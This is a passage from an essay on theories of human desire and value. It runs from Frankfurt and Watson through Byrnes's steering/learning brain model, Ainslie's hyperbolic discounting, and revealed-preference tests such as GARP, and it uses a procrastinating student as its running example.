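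Frankfurt's distinction gives the student an answer to anyone who says her ranking at noon has no more authority than her ranking at ten. If she still wishes at ten that she wanted to study, tiredness hasn't changed her second-order volition, and she is like the unwilling addict. But if she's happy to be browsing at ten, the distinction doesn't help her much.

A second-order desire is still only a desire, and in 1975 the philosopher Gary Watson asked why it should have any special authority. Suppose the student wants to want to study, but suspects that this wish is her father's and would like to be rid of it. She now has a third-order desire that opposes her second-order one, and a fourth-order desire could oppose the third. If she stops at some level only because she hasn't thought any further, she is a wanton about her highest desires.

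Frankfurt first replied that someone can commit herself decisively to a desire, and that the commitment then settles the matter at every higher level. This sounds arbitrary, but he later compared it to checking a sum. Someone could check for ever, but stops once he's confident of the answer, because he expects further checks to agree. Later still, Frankfurt held that a person identifies with a desire when she is satisfied with it, meaning she has no inclination to change how things stand. This stops the regress without requiring another desire at the top. But people can also be satisfied because they're tired, or because nobody ever suggested an alternative.

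Watson did without the levels. Following Plato, he distinguished what a person values from what she merely desires. Her values are the ends she would name, when calm and honest with herself, as making up a good life. In one of his examples, a mother has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. She doesn't think drowning the child would be even slightly good, so the urge gives her no reason to weigh against the child's life. Likewise, when the student judges that studying is worthwhile, she is judging the studying and needn't form any view about her own desires.

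*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that this only moves the regress from desires to values. If Watson's values are rational, there should be reasons for holding them and for putting them above desire, but Watson gives no criteria for telling whether such reasons exist. The student's belief that law is worthwhile could have come from her father just as easily as her wish to want to study could.

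This is a good objection if the theory is supposed to identify the values she ought to have, but it is weaker against the more modest claim that her values show where she stands, since people can take a stand for bad reasons. Watson later conceded a different problem, that people sometimes wholeheartedly do things they don't judge to be best. Someone who stays at a party knowing she'd be better off in bed needn't feel that an alien force is keeping her there. Michael Bratman has suggested that a desire gets its authority from its place in the plans and policies that hold a person's life together over time. That might explain why the degree counts for more than one evening's browsing, though it favours whatever she has already built her life around.

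Frankfurt and Watson mainly offer accounts of ownership, which people use to answer the ethical question. These accounts don't answer the causal question, because the unwilling addict disapproves of the drug and takes it anyway. Evidence that people's approval follows whichever desire is strongest at the time, or changes with how they are asked, would count against these accounts.

A commenter on Alexander's 2011 argument raised a related worry. His desire to read TV Tropes, a website about storytelling conventions, might feel alien when he should be preparing for a job interview but perfectly acceptable once the interview was over. He thought that many of the desires people disown would stop being alien to them if they were achieving their other goals. If so, the student objects to Reddit only this week, and her disapproval depends on her circumstances in much the same way as the desire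 does.

### Pleasure as a common currency

Another approach looks at how the evening feels to her, rather than at what she approves of. To study how people weigh needs as different as warmth and rest, the physiologist Michel Cabanac had volunteers walk on a treadmill. In some sessions he set the room's temperature and let them choose the treadmill's slope, and in others he did the reverse. When the room was colder, they chose a steeper climb, which warmed them up but tired them more. They also rated how pleasant or unpleasant the temperature and the exercise felt, and tended to choose combinations with the best total rating.

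In other experiments, Cabanac paid people to put up with painful muscular effort or cold, and offered rats tasty food that they could reach only by leaving a warm nest for a freezing corridor. He concluded that pleasure is a common currency that lets an animal compare otherwise unrelated things.

The ratings are consistent with the choices, but that doesn't show that people use their feelings to weigh cold against fatigue. An unconscious process might compare the two and produce both the choice and the feeling. Keramati and Gutkin's model adds up an animal's needs without including feelings.

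The single scale is disputed too. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that evolution gave organisms many partly independent mechanisms for telling good conditions from bad ones, working over different distances and times, and that nothing combines their outputs into one score. Cabanac could still be right about two discomforts on a treadmill, but choosing a career involves many more considerations, most of which produce no particular feeling at the moment of choice.

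The psychologist Axel Cleeremans and the neuroscientist Catherine Tallon-Baudry make a more ambitious claim, that experience is what gives outcomes value for a subject. They argue that creatures care about what they experience, and that this motivates them to do one thing rather than another. On this view, the planning version of the blue-minimizing robot can subtract points for every blue cell without anything being good or bad for it.

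Heylighen reaches a similar conclusion by asking what is at stake for a living thing. An organism must keep rebuilding itself or die, so events can help or harm it. He takes feelings to be the experience of being affected in this way. He thinks language models acquire preferences for some responses over others but have no feelings about them, because nothing in a prompt threatens or supports their continued existence.

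Even if only feelings have value, someone still has to decide which feelings to count. A commenter on Alexander's 2009 post illustrated this with three hungry rats that can see food on the far side of an electrified floor. The moderately stupid rat waits until its hunger hurts as much as the shock would, and then crosses. The smarter rat realises it will have to cross eventually, so it crosses at once to avoid the extra hunger. The really stupid rat notices that stepping on the floor means feeling both hunger and the shock, which is always worse than hunger alone, so it stays where it is and starves.

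The commenter said he did his homework like the moderately stupid rat. All three rats are trying to reduce their discomfort, but only the smart one adds up discomfort it isn't feeling yet. The student should probably stay on Reddit if she counts only how the next minute will feel, but she should probably study if she counts the whole year. Nobody feels a whole year at once, so anyone who wants to count the year's feelings needs the planner to imagine them and add them up.

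This version mainly answers the evaluative question. Cabanac's common currency also answers the causal one, but animals and people sometimes work hard for things they don't enjoy, which is evidence against it. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry's claim about what makes outcomes matter would need a different kind of counterexample, such as a mother who wants her children to be happy after her death, when she won't experience anything. A defender can point out that the children will experience that happiness, or that the thought of it comforts her now. But she wants their happiness, not the comfort, which suggests that people can value things that make no difference to their own experience.

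### Setting goals in conscious thought

Heylighen gives the planner a larger role. In his account, simple mechanisms react to what an animal senses, as when it spits out a bitter berry, and later ones react to what it imagines. Someone who sees a thorn bush can picture stepping into it and go around. Humans can also imagine a wide range of possible futures, some attractive and some repellent. Through conscious reflection, they explore these futures and choose one that looks both good and reachable as a goal.

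The mechanisms that evaluate these futures have different priorities, which must be reconciled. Heylighen says this happens in the global workspace, which he describes as a discussion forum in the brain. He calls the ability to set one's own goals in this way autotely, from the Greek for "self" and "goal".

This supports the conscious self less than it first seems to, because goals are conscious in this account but most values aren't. People are aware of only a small part of what guides their judgements, and often can't explain why something strikes them as beautiful or unfair. Heylighen gives the example of King Midas, who consciously valued gold, wished that everything he touched would turn into it, and forgot that he also wanted to eat and to hug his family. The student's study plan could have a milder version of the same fault. She made it at noon with her degree in mind, and may have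 left out other things she cares about, such as seeing her friends. The plan would still express her conscious goal, but would be an incomplete guide to her values.

Alexander gives the planner even less power in *Willpower, Human and Machine*, where it competes with instincts. The winner depends partly on built-in rules and partly on which side has been better at earning reinforcement in the past. He suggests that an AI system trained on some task might develop in the same way, learning quick reflexes first and a planner later. The planner would start out worse than the reflexes at most tasks, so the system would have to learn when to rely on it. If the student works like this, her planner steers towards a degree but doesn't determine how much control it has. Alexander said he didn't know how true this story was.

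Beren Millidge, who has worked on neuroscience and machine learning, suggests that human values are mostly linguistic concepts people pick up from their culture. This would be a reason to take the planner's words more seriously. In his account, a child hears people talk about fairness or hard work and learns those concepts much as she learns any others, by getting better at predicting what she hears. Praise and blame then attach reward to them. Later, the planning systems at the front of her brain can use the concepts directly when she asks herself what she should do and works out what would fit the answer.

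Millidge expects this kind of planning to matter most when a person's bodily needs are met. A starving student looks for food, largely regardless of her values. A well-fed student with a free evening gets much less guidance from her body, so ideas about what a good student does influence her more. She gives in to temptation when habits trained by simpler rewards pull against those ideas. If that's right, the words she uses to describe her values are part of how she values things, not just a story she tells about her behaviour.

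But she has had little control over where those words came from. Millidge thinks that when people hear two ideas together often enough, the appeal of one can transfer to the other, even when they have no logical connection, and that most propaganda works this way. Her habits of thought can also outlast the values that produced them. She can consciously state values that she didn't consciously choose. Millidge describes his proposal as speculative and almost certainly wrong in many details. It would be much less plausible if people who had lost their language after a stroke still cared about fairness and kept their long-term commitments as well as before.

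The planner version answers the causal question, at least for goals, so it depends on what conscious thought contributes to decisions. Psychologists disagree sharply about this. The Association for Psychological Science's *Mining the Unconscious* argues that people can make decisions, resist temptation and plan their futures nonconsciously. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* argues that there is little evidence that the unconscious helps us decide, and that people have to think through tricky decisions themselves. The planner has no special ability to set goals if the first view is right, but if the second is right, Alexander conceded too much in 2009 by granting that the unconscious determines what people do.

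### Is consciousness just public relations?

Several of Alexander's critics thought he was identifying with the wrong part of himself. One said that at least 90% of the mind is unconscious most of the time, and compared consciousness to a public relations department, which doesn't run the company and may not even know what the company is doing.

The percentage doesn't matter much. Another commenter asked whether the driver of a large vehicle should identify with the vehicle because it weighs much more than his brain. Also, most of what the student's brain does, such as keeping her balance and recognising letters, doesn't involve a competing view about how to spend the evening.

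The comparison with a press office is more serious, because a press office says whatever makes the company look good. In *Hidden Motives*, a conversation on the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, Hanson distinguishes the plan in a person's head from distal motives, the evolutionary pressures that shaped a kind of behaviour. The idea that consciousness evolved to manage our reputations is about distal motives, so it could be true even if the student's plan has nothing to do with her reputation.

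Alexander makes a similar point about sex in *Willpower, Human and Machine*. He knows that evolution gave him a sex drive because sex led to reproduction, but this doesn't make him want to donate to hundreds of sperm banks. He does want children, because he likes them. People may likewise have evolved ambition because it impressed potential allies, but the student may still want to be a lawyer.

A sincere conscious mind can still be a poor judge of what a person wants. Hanson argued in *Doubting My Far Mind* that almost any simple description of what he wanted for the distant future had counterexamples, and that he couldn't trust his abstract thinking to identify what he really wanted. When he felt insecure, he would pursue success as other people understood it, and when he felt comfortable, he would do whatever appealed to him, as long as it didn't threaten his basic position in life. But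 he reached this conclusion by thinking about it, and he limited what his impulses could do, so he wasn't simply letting them run his life.

Conscious moral thinking also relies on reactions that it doesn't produce. One commenter on Alexander's 2011 argument described people revising a moral principle after a philosopher shows that it has a horrible consequence, because the consequence feels wrong. The feeling comes from the unconscious, and the conscious mind treats it as evidence. If so, Alexander can't attribute morality to the conscious mind alone. He can say that the conscious mind decides which reactions to accept, as he did when he rejected his preference for the photogenic American. But he presumably rejected it because it seemed unfair, and that judgement may also have begun as an unconscious reaction.

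## Accounts with a hidden process or competing parts

In 2009, Wei Dai drew largely on Robin Hanson's writing to imagine an agent with two halves. The ignorant half makes all the day-to-day decisions, unlike the press office that Alexander's critic had in mind. Dai offered the agent as a test for anyone who hoped to extract a person's preferences and put them in a well-defined form. A method that couldn't handle an agent this simple would be unlikely to work on a human.

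### The master and the slave

Dai's model agent has two halves, a master that stands for the unconscious part of a mind and a slave that stands for the conscious part. The master wants health, sex, status and power, and a fairly simple utility function could describe those wants. It can't move the agent's body, but it can make the slave feel pleasure or pain and change the slave's terminal values, the things the slave wants for their own sake.

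The slave chooses everything the agent does and says. It seeks pleasure, avoids pain and pursues whatever other values the master has most recently given it. It doesn't know that the master exists. As far as it can tell, pleasures and pains just follow certain events, and its interests sometimes change for no reason.

Suppose the master makes the slave obsessed with number theory, because a good mathematician can win status. The slave then does number theory because it loves the subject. Years later the master sees a way to win more status elsewhere, and the slave suddenly feels that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and that it should go into politics and philanthropy. Dai had Bertrand Russell in mind, and later said he had come to feel much more empathy for people who change course like this.

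The model accounts for some odd facts about people. Most people like pleasure but would refuse to live with an electrode in the brain's pleasure circuits, and they can't quite say why. In the model, someone with the electrode has little chance of sex, status or power, so the master gives the slave a value against it. People who seek power for altruistic reasons often lose their altruism once the power is secure. In the model, their altruism can be real until the master has no more use for it. The model also explains why people develop passions as different as astronomy and model trains, since different pursuits bring status to different people.

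Dai's model doesn't explain the student, and Dai said that it ignores akrasia completely. In Scott Alexander's account, her conscious mind decides what she says and her unconscious decides what she does. Dai gives her conscious mind control of both and uses the unconscious to explain where her wants come from. The unconscious master in his model could give her an ambition to be a lawyer without making contract law enjoyable, but with that much power over her, it would be doing its job badly.

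### Whose preferences to extract

Dai saw three candidates. If we treat the agent as one individual, the master's values seem to be the real ones, and the slave's values seem to be means to them. Similarly, a delivery company's software may contain a routine that finds short routes, but we wouldn't conclude that the company values short routes for their own sake. On this whole-person view, the person's aims never shift, because only the slave's values change and those are just means. But an assistant that followed this view would help the mathematician gain status, perhaps by steering him out of mathematics, and he would sincerely protest.

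One commenter added that if the master's preferences count because the master shapes the slave's values, then the rest of the universe should count too, since the master reacts to it. That goes too far, because the weather shapes people's wants without steering them towards anything. But parents and advertisers do steer people, and their influence doesn't make their preferences the person's own.

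The second candidate is the slave alone. It is supposed to be the conscious half, and perhaps only conscious beings matter morally. It could also program an altruistic AI and switch it on before the master had time to delete the altruism. But its values aren't stable. Someone who extracted them in the mathematician's thirties would get number theory, but twenty years later would get philanthropy. Dai thought this element of chance seemed wrong. Another commenter imagined extracting the slave's values from a young boy, who would then spend eternity with sweets and video games, still finding girls disgusting. Waiting until he grows up gives a better answer, but it also gives the master more time to shape the slave's values.

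The third candidate is a compromise between the two halves. Dai thought this came closest to Hanson's position, but admitted that he didn't understand the reason for it. If the master isn't conscious, it's hard to see what anyone owes it. One commenter said that if he were the slave, he would count the master's preferences exactly as much as he cared about the master, but this gives the slave the final say, so it isn't much of a compromise.

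Another commenter asked what the slave would say if told about the master. Dai's description doesn't settle this. The mathematician might be horrified to learn why he loves number theory, or he might not care and keep working. It would be useful to know which, because a value seems safer to act on if the person still holds it after learning where it came from.

### Is the master just evolution?

Michael Vassar, then head of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with advanced AI, thought that Dai had misidentified the master, and that the master is evolution and the slave is the brain. Evolution gave us pain, but it can't turn pain off whenever it is inconvenient. If a master inside the head could do that, torture wouldn't hurt, because a prisoner who betrays his friends under torture loses the status the master wants.

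Vassar also found it implausible that a master interested in sex and power would choose number theory. He suggested that societies need people to pay sustained attention to unnatural tasks, such as digging or hunting whales, and that people therefore evolved a general tendency to become obsessed with whatever those around them encourage. Mathematics would be a misfiring of that tendency.

Hanson replied that he read Dai as describing a part of the unconscious mind that can watch what the conscious mind does and thinks, and react. Evolution can't do this, because it changes people only over generations. The two readings therefore differ on the facts. If a mathematician's field lost all its prestige but his friends still encouraged him warmly, a master that tracks his prospects should let his passion fade, but on Vassar's account the encouragement should keep it going.

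The argument from torture works against a master with full control over pain. It doesn't rule out a master that can change a person's interests but has only a clumsy influence on pain. Soldiers sometimes fail to notice a wound until the fighting is over, so pain adjusts to circumstances to some extent.

### Players and characters

The writer Sarah Constantin, who credits the idea to her husband, Andrew Rettek, divides the mind into a player and a character, as in games such as Dungeons & Dragons. Before the game starts, the player builds a character by choosing its strengths and weaknesses. During the game, the character can use only the abilities the player chose. In her analogy, the player is the whole mind, which selects strategies unconsciously. The character is what it feels like to carry out those strategies.

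If the player decides a task is unimportant, the character forgets to do it. If an alliance with someone would be useful, the character finds that she likes him. A person who says "I did care, I just forgot" is telling the truth about the character. On this account, the student's player may have judged law a poor investment, and she would experience that judgement as boredom with the chapter.

Constantin also applies this to morality. When people call somebody good or bad, they are making one move in a strategy that their players set up. The player has no feelings or virtues, so she thinks it makes no sense to call it a hero or a villain.

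Her own baby's behaviour shows a weakness in the account. He wanted to nurse at night, which made it harder for her to conceive a rival sibling. She supposes he simply felt that he missed her. A commenter pointed out that nothing in the baby needs to work out that night feeds delay siblings, because evolution could have favoured babies who wanted their mothers at night. The same commenter observed that politicians who sincerely believe convenient things may have risen because their party promotes such people. In both cases the strategy comes at least partly from outside the person, so it can't show that the person's whole mind is a cunning optimiser.

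Another commenter doubted that the player was cunning, since even very broad patterns of behaviour often don't fit any effective strategy, and asked how anyone could prove the model wrong. Constantin's example of changing a player's strategy is exposure therapy, in which someone repeatedly encounters a harmless thing they fear, nothing bad happens, and the fear fades. This is good evidence that fear responds to experience more than to argument, but ordinary learning would explain the result as well as the player model does.

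### Opinions as strategies

Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI safety, kept Constantin's two levels and made the player a learning process. In his version, the brain searches through possible arrangements of emotional reactions, tastes and identities, guided by reward. The character is the arrangement the brain has reached so far.

Sotala criticised Stuart Armstrong's proposal to combine a person's preferences into a single consistent set that an AI system could use. Armstrong had noticed that people give different political opinions when a pollster changes the order of the questions, and inferred that their values are underdefined. Sotala replied that these opinions are strategies for getting something else, not values, and that changing the order changes which information the learning process uses when it picks a strategy.

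He thought people's reactions often work this way. Someone may be upset by a coworker's criticism and end up crying in therapy because her father never said he was proud of her. An assistant that dealt only with the criticism would miss most of the problem.

Desires about desires can also be learned strategies. A person may want to be more generous because generosity has won them admiration. The disapproval Frankfurt's unwilling addict feels towards his own craving could be a learned strategy too. Even so, it might deserve to prevail over the craving. A wish that began as a way of pleasing people can outlast the need to please them, and its origin doesn't show that the addict would be better off without it.

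Sotala gives a deliberately silly example of what could go wrong. A woman consciously believes there should be as much cheesecake as possible. She generally feels unsafe, and part of her brain has learned to associate cheesecake with safety, so she unconsciously expects that enough cheesecake would make her feel secure. An AI system extracts her conscious values and fills the world with cheesecake. She doesn't feel any safer, and her elaborate theories about why cheesecake is the best use of matter begin to seem hollow.

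Sotala himself raised the best objection to the view that the AI system should have served the learning process instead: such a process may have no values. It receives rewards and changes the brain in response. It has no concept of human extinction, or perhaps even of personal survival, because only the character can think about such things. He compared saying that the player has values to saying that a neuron values firing.

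It isn't even clear that the player pursues pleasure. Sotala has at times known techniques that would make him happy and not used them. A friend of his could reach states of intense bliss by meditating, but said they became rather stale after a while. People who get the job they always wanted are often pleased for a time and then start wanting something else, as if reaching one target led the learning process to set another. Sotala concluded that whatever we call human values must involve both levels, but said he was confused about how.

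Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, replied that he is a character and doesn't particularly care what his player wants. His position is consistent, but the woman with the cheesecake could have said the same the day before her wish came true. She had a good reason to find out what the cheesecake was for, even if her player had no authority over her.

### A brain that learns and a brain that steers

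Byrnes also suggested that the character might be in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and the player in the regions beneath it. Another commenter objected that the woman learned to expect safety from cheesecake, so the expectation must be in her cortex along with her conscious beliefs. This seems right, and it means that a division between brain regions won't match the division between conscious and unconscious.

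In Byrnes's later, fuller account, over 90% of the human brain by volume belongs to the learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, the cerebellum and several deeper structures. It starts with more or less random connections, and its output is useless until experience improves it. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem. Genes specify its circuits in detail, and it sends signals, including rewards, that shape what the learning subsystem learns. With similar learning machinery, a squirrel can learn to bury nuts and a person can learn to seek high status because their rewards are different.

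Fear of spiders shows how the two work together. A circuit in the brainstem sets off alarm when it detects small, dark, scuttling shapes. The cortex receives the alarm along with a detailed picture of the scene, learns that spiders are scary, and can then plan to stay out of the cellar. The brainstem needs its own crude vision because the cortex learns its categories from scratch, so genes can't specify in advance which cortical neurons will represent spiders.

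For the same reason, nothing in the student's steering subsystem represents contract law, a degree or Reddit. The subsystem can affect her evening plans only by responding to her cortex's signals about what she expects to feel. Byrnes thinks this makes emotions easy to mislead. If the cortex predicts fear, lower circuits often produce real fear, which then seems to confirm the prediction. If the student expects to feel dread when she opens the textbook, she may well feel it, and the habit could last for decades.

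This makes it hard to say which part of her ranks outcomes, because ranking the degree above an evening's browsing takes both the steering and learning subsystems. The steering subsystem supplies the signals of good and bad but contains no concept of a career. The learning subsystem contains that concept, but without the signals it would have had no basis for ranking one career above another.

The anatomical evidence fits the division but doesn't prove it. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, observes that the greatest variety of neuron types is in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons, but they consist largely of repeated modules. We'd expect this if one part needs many specialised circuits and the other needs a lot of capacity for learning. Asterisk's *The Sweet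 Lesson of Neuroscience* calls Byrnes's work a remarkable synthesis, though its author was already sympathetic, having argued since 2016 that evolution equipped the brain with many specific signals for training the cortex.

### Desires that people are proud of

Hunger and fear of spiders don't explain why the student would be proud to want a law degree. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes addresses desires like this by proposing an innate drive he calls Approval Reward. Roughly, it feels good in itself for people to believe that others, especially those they admire, think well of them.

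His argument for an innate drive depends on how he thinks the brain learns. In his view, a person does something either because it has regularly led to reward within a second or so, or because she consciously wants something else, as when she goes upstairs to fetch a sweater. People who enjoy being liked aren't usually thinking about its long-term benefits, so being liked must itself be rewarding. Someone can long to be a film star without knowing the word "status". If learning can connect an action to a much later reward, this argument is much weaker.

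Suppose the student admires her tutor, who loves the law. When she thinks of herself as wanting to study, she also imagines what her tutor would think of that, and this immediately feels good. She gets no such feeling from thinking of herself as wanting to browse. So she wants to study and likes wanting to, which is close to what Alexander meant by an ego-syntonic desire.

Bryan Caplan also attributed her stated wish to her need to look good, but he thought the wish was largely for show. In Byrnes's account, the need to look good produces a real wish. That need can affect her even when she is alone, because she can still imagine her tutor's opinion. Byrnes's account fits Alexander's experience of secretly trying techniques against procrastination better than Caplan's does.

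The proposal is less comfortable for anyone who trusts the reflecting planner for her ability to approve or disapprove of urges, because her approval would depend on a drive she didn't choose, much as her thirst does. Byrnes offers sociopaths as evidence that moral understanding isn't enough. The ones he has known could explain what honour and justice require but weren't motivated by them. Still, having a cause doesn't make her approval worthless, and Byrnes himself sides with the character.

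One commenter on *Social drives 2* agreed that a desire for approval could make people follow norms, but couldn't see why anyone would have started punishing those who break them. Punishing a liar wins approval only if people already take it as a sign of honesty. Byrnes answered that people get angry at those who make their lives worse, as when one sister wants sushi, the other wants pizza, and their parents will buy only one. From this, everybody learns that anger at an action usually means disapproval of it. Carol can then impress Doris, who values honesty, by getting angry at Ella for lying.

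The answer is plausible, but Byrnes says he hasn't worked out how a sister turns into an enemy. He suspects that two groups of neurons that inhibit each other track friends and enemies. As far as he knows, nobody has found these groups.

### Bargains among learned circuits

Quintin Pope, who also works on AI alignment, focuses more on how reward changes the brain. Reward strengthens the circuits that were active shortly before it. After years of this, a person has many learned circuits, each of which becomes active in situations like those that formed it. Pope treats the person's values as bargains among these circuits.

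Parental praise for good school reports may have strengthened one set of the student's circuits, and late-night conversations online may have strengthened another. A library desk activates the first set and a phone on the sofa activates the second. Each active circuit can make a plan more or less attractive to her, and these effects combine without any literal negotiation. She may therefore find it easiest to study in a café with a friend, because both sets make that plan more attractive. Circuits that draw on her knowledge of the future can also add to the appeal of plans that protect their own influence, such as installing a website blocker.

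Pope's account explains, without assuming a hidden controlling process, why a person would refuse the electrode. Someone who has never had an electrode has no circuit that formed around it, but she has many that favour her friends, her work and her children. When she imagines the operation, those circuits weigh against it. Reward shaped all of them without becoming their aim, so there is no hidden target to extract.

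An argument from genetics also supports the view that the mind has competing parts. A commenter on Constantin's account doubted that DNA could encode a full description of what helps a person reproduce, but thought it might encode something simpler, such as a subsystem that tracks social status. A mind built from such subsystems would contain many parts that sometimes bargain and sometimes undermine one another, much like the divided human in Jan Kulveit's sketch. Sotala adds that a bad experience can create a part devoted to keeping it from happening again.

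Theorists risk inventing a new part for every action, just as defenders of the whole person risk inventing a new aim. Pope's version at least suggests a test. If circuits depend on the situations that formed them, then moving the student from the sofa to the library should change what she wants even when she is equally tired in both places. If only her tiredness matters, the move should make little difference.

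### Bargaining with tomorrow

The psychiatrist George Ainslie divides a person by time. The competing parties in his account are the motives that are strongest at successive moments, each of which has to deal with the fact that others will follow. They conflict because of the way people discount delayed rewards. In the formula that Ainslie uses, a reward of size A that is D hours away has the present value

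$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

where k measures how impatient the person is. This is hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply over the first few hours of delay and more gently after that.

Suppose that an evening on Reddit is worth 5 to the student at the moment she starts it, at ten at night. Studying instead is worth 12, but she gets the benefit at ten the next morning, when she understands her seminar. Let k be 0.2 per hour. At noon, Reddit is 10 hours away and the seminar is 22 hours away, so

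$$V(\text{Reddit}) = \frac{5}{1 + 0.2 \times 10} \approx 1.7, \qquad V(\text{study}) = \frac{12}{1 + 0.2 \times 22} \approx 2.2.$$

She plans to study. At ten at night, Reddit is available immediately and the seminar is still 12 hours away:

$$V(\text{Reddit}) = 5, \qquad V(\text{study}) = \frac{12}{1 + 0.2 \times 12} \approx 3.5.$$

She browses. The two values cross at about 6.25 in the evening, although only the time has changed. If she discounted exponentially, both rewards would gain the same percentage in value every hour, so whichever was ahead at noon would still be ahead at ten.

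If delay rather than tiredness causes her reversal, she will abandon the plan however rested she is. In that case, bringing the benefit forward should help, for example by arranging to discuss the chapter with a friend at half past ten that night.

Ainslie thinks the student at noon can influence what she does at ten without a separate faculty of willpower, by treating tonight's choice as a precedent. If she believes that browsing tonight means browsing every night, then at ten she is choosing between two series of evenings. Over four nights, with the same numbers, browsing is worth about 6.66 and studying about 6.59, so she still browses. Over five nights, browsing is worth 6.9 and studying 7.1, so she studies. Adding nights favours studying because, when both rewards are far away, hyperbolic discounting gives the earlier one little advantage over the larger one.

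Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating once, but both do better if they keep cooperating. Each evening's student would like a night off while all the others study, but she holds back because she expects that if she cheats, the others will too. This explains why people look so hard for exceptions. If tonight is her birthday, she can browse without damaging the precedent, and next week she may find another excuse. It also explains how a rule can become a burden, since a person who fears that one lapse will ruin everything may keep to her rule when breaking it would do her good.

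On Ainslie's account, the resolution made at noon is an offer from one party to the others. It has no special authority as the voice of the conscious self, and the person who turns it down at ten may be just as conscious and reflective. But the parties all value both the browsing and the seminar, and they compare them using the same formula, so a defender of the whole person could describe them as one agent in an awkward position. This agent, though, has no single ranking that holds from noon until ten, and she has to create one by making promises she can't force herself to keep.

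### Do people optimise anything?

All these accounts still have something in the student that pursues an aim. A more radical account holds that people don't optimise at all. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued that organisms carry out adaptations and don't try to maximise their fitness, their success in leaving descendants. People like sugar because ancestors who liked it got enough calories, and they still like it now that it rots their teeth.

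A stronger version of this view removes the master from Dai's model and puts nothing in its place. One commenter on the model thought that people are like slaves whose masters have died. On this account, pleasure and pain control us and once served a purpose, but nothing with coherent goals uses them any more. The student's browsing and studying would then both resemble the blue-minimizing robot firing at a hologram. We might think she has aims only because we're used to describing people that way.

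This argument is convincing about fitness, but it doesn't follow that people optimise nothing, because an adaptation can itself be an optimiser. A chess program only executes its code, but that code compares moves by where they lead and searches for another attack if the opponent blocks one. The robot also executes code, so executing code can't be what makes it aimless.

The student sometimes gets round obstacles as the chess program does. She can't have evolved a fixed response to a shut library, yet she finds somewhere else to study, and she could explain in advance what would make her give up. On another evening she may click on thread after thread with no aim. The claim that people execute adaptations is true of both evenings, so we can't use it to tell on which one she was pursuing an aim.

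## What choices alone can reveal

An observer could follow the student for a year and record everything she chose and everything she could have chosen instead. That record seems like it should show what she was aiming at. Economists have an exact test for part of this. They can tell whether a set of choices could have come from someone with a single stable ranking, without asking her anything or knowing the ranking.

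### Two baskets of fruit

Suppose the student has £8 to spend on fruit on Monday, when apples cost £1 and oranges cost £2. She buys 2 apples and 3 oranges. On Tuesday she has £8 again, but the prices have swapped, and she buys 3 apples and 2 oranges. On each day, she could have bought the other day's basket for £7 and had £1 left. If she always prefers more fruit to less, no single ranking fits both choices, because each basket would have to rank above the other.

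Longer chains of choices can contain the same kind of contradiction, as when someone picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules them all out. Let $p_i$ be the prices on day i and $x_i$ the basket she bought that day. She directly reveals a preference for $x_i$ over $x_j$ if she could have afforded $x_j$ on day i, which means that $p_i \cdot x_i \ge p_i \cdot x_j$. Whenever a chain of such preferences leads from $x_i$ down to $x_j$, GARP requires that

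$$p_j \cdot x_j \le p_j \cdot x_i.$$

GARP requires that when someone buys the lower-ranked of two baskets, the higher-ranked one isn't cheaper that day. The student violates this because on both days she chose an £8 basket over a £7 one. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that, assuming a person always wants more, a finite set of choices satisfies GARP exactly when those choices all maximise a single utility function.

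Few people are perfectly consistent, so Afriat also proposed an index of how far they fall short. It is the largest fraction, up to 1, to which we can shrink every budget so that no contradictions remain. If we count only £7 of the student's £8 each day, she could only just have afforded the other basket, and the contradiction disappears. Her index is therefore 7/8, or 0.875. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (Polisson and Quah, 2024) interprets the shortfall as overspending, meaning that a person pays more than she needs to for the level of utility she wants. On this interpretation, the student wastes up to an eighth of the money she spends on fruit.

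### Dutch households and New York drinkers

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 problems of this kind over the internet. In each one, the participant divided points between two accounts, and giving up a point in one account usually added more than one point to the other. A computer then chose one account at random, with equal chances, and only the points in that account counted. Someone could take a risk by putting everything in the account that gave more points, or play safe by splitting the points. At the end, the researchers paid each person for one of the 25 problems, at €0.25 a point.

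The average index was 0.881, almost the same as the student's. Men and younger, richer and better-educated people were more consistent. The largest of these gaps, between old and young, was about 5 percentage points. Choi and colleagues also found that households had 15 to 19 percent more wealth when the person who managed their money scored one standard deviation higher. This association hardly changed when the researchers added further controls, such as past income.

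They take this as evidence that consistency reflects a general ability to make good decisions. If they're right, someone with a low score may still have a stable ranking. She may be bad at applying it to graphs on a screen, or her hand may have slipped on the mouse.

A high score doesn't show that a participant is optimising anything either. If she clicked on the same end of the line every time, putting all her points in the first account, she would get a perfect score of 1, because her choices fit a utility function that counts only that account. But the two accounts were equally likely to pay out, so she would have earned more on average by choosing the second whenever its points were cheaper. Twenty-nine people followed almost exactly this same-end pattern. They may have been responding in a fixed way, like the blue-minimizing robot, and we can't use GARP to distinguish that from a real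 preference.

To catch such cases, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of every choice, with the two accounts swapped, because anyone who cares only about money should treat the accounts alike. The average index then fell to 0.733. This is a better test of whether people were pursuing money, but it works only because the researchers assumed that people ought to pursue it.

Consistency doesn't require a sophisticated mind. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* applies the same test to a worm about a millimetre long and concludes that the worm chooses as if maximising utility. Worms can be inconsistent too. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that worms given three odours at carefully selected doses preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. If a worm can satisfy the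 axiom, the fact that a person satisfies it is hardly evidence that her conscious mind made the choices.

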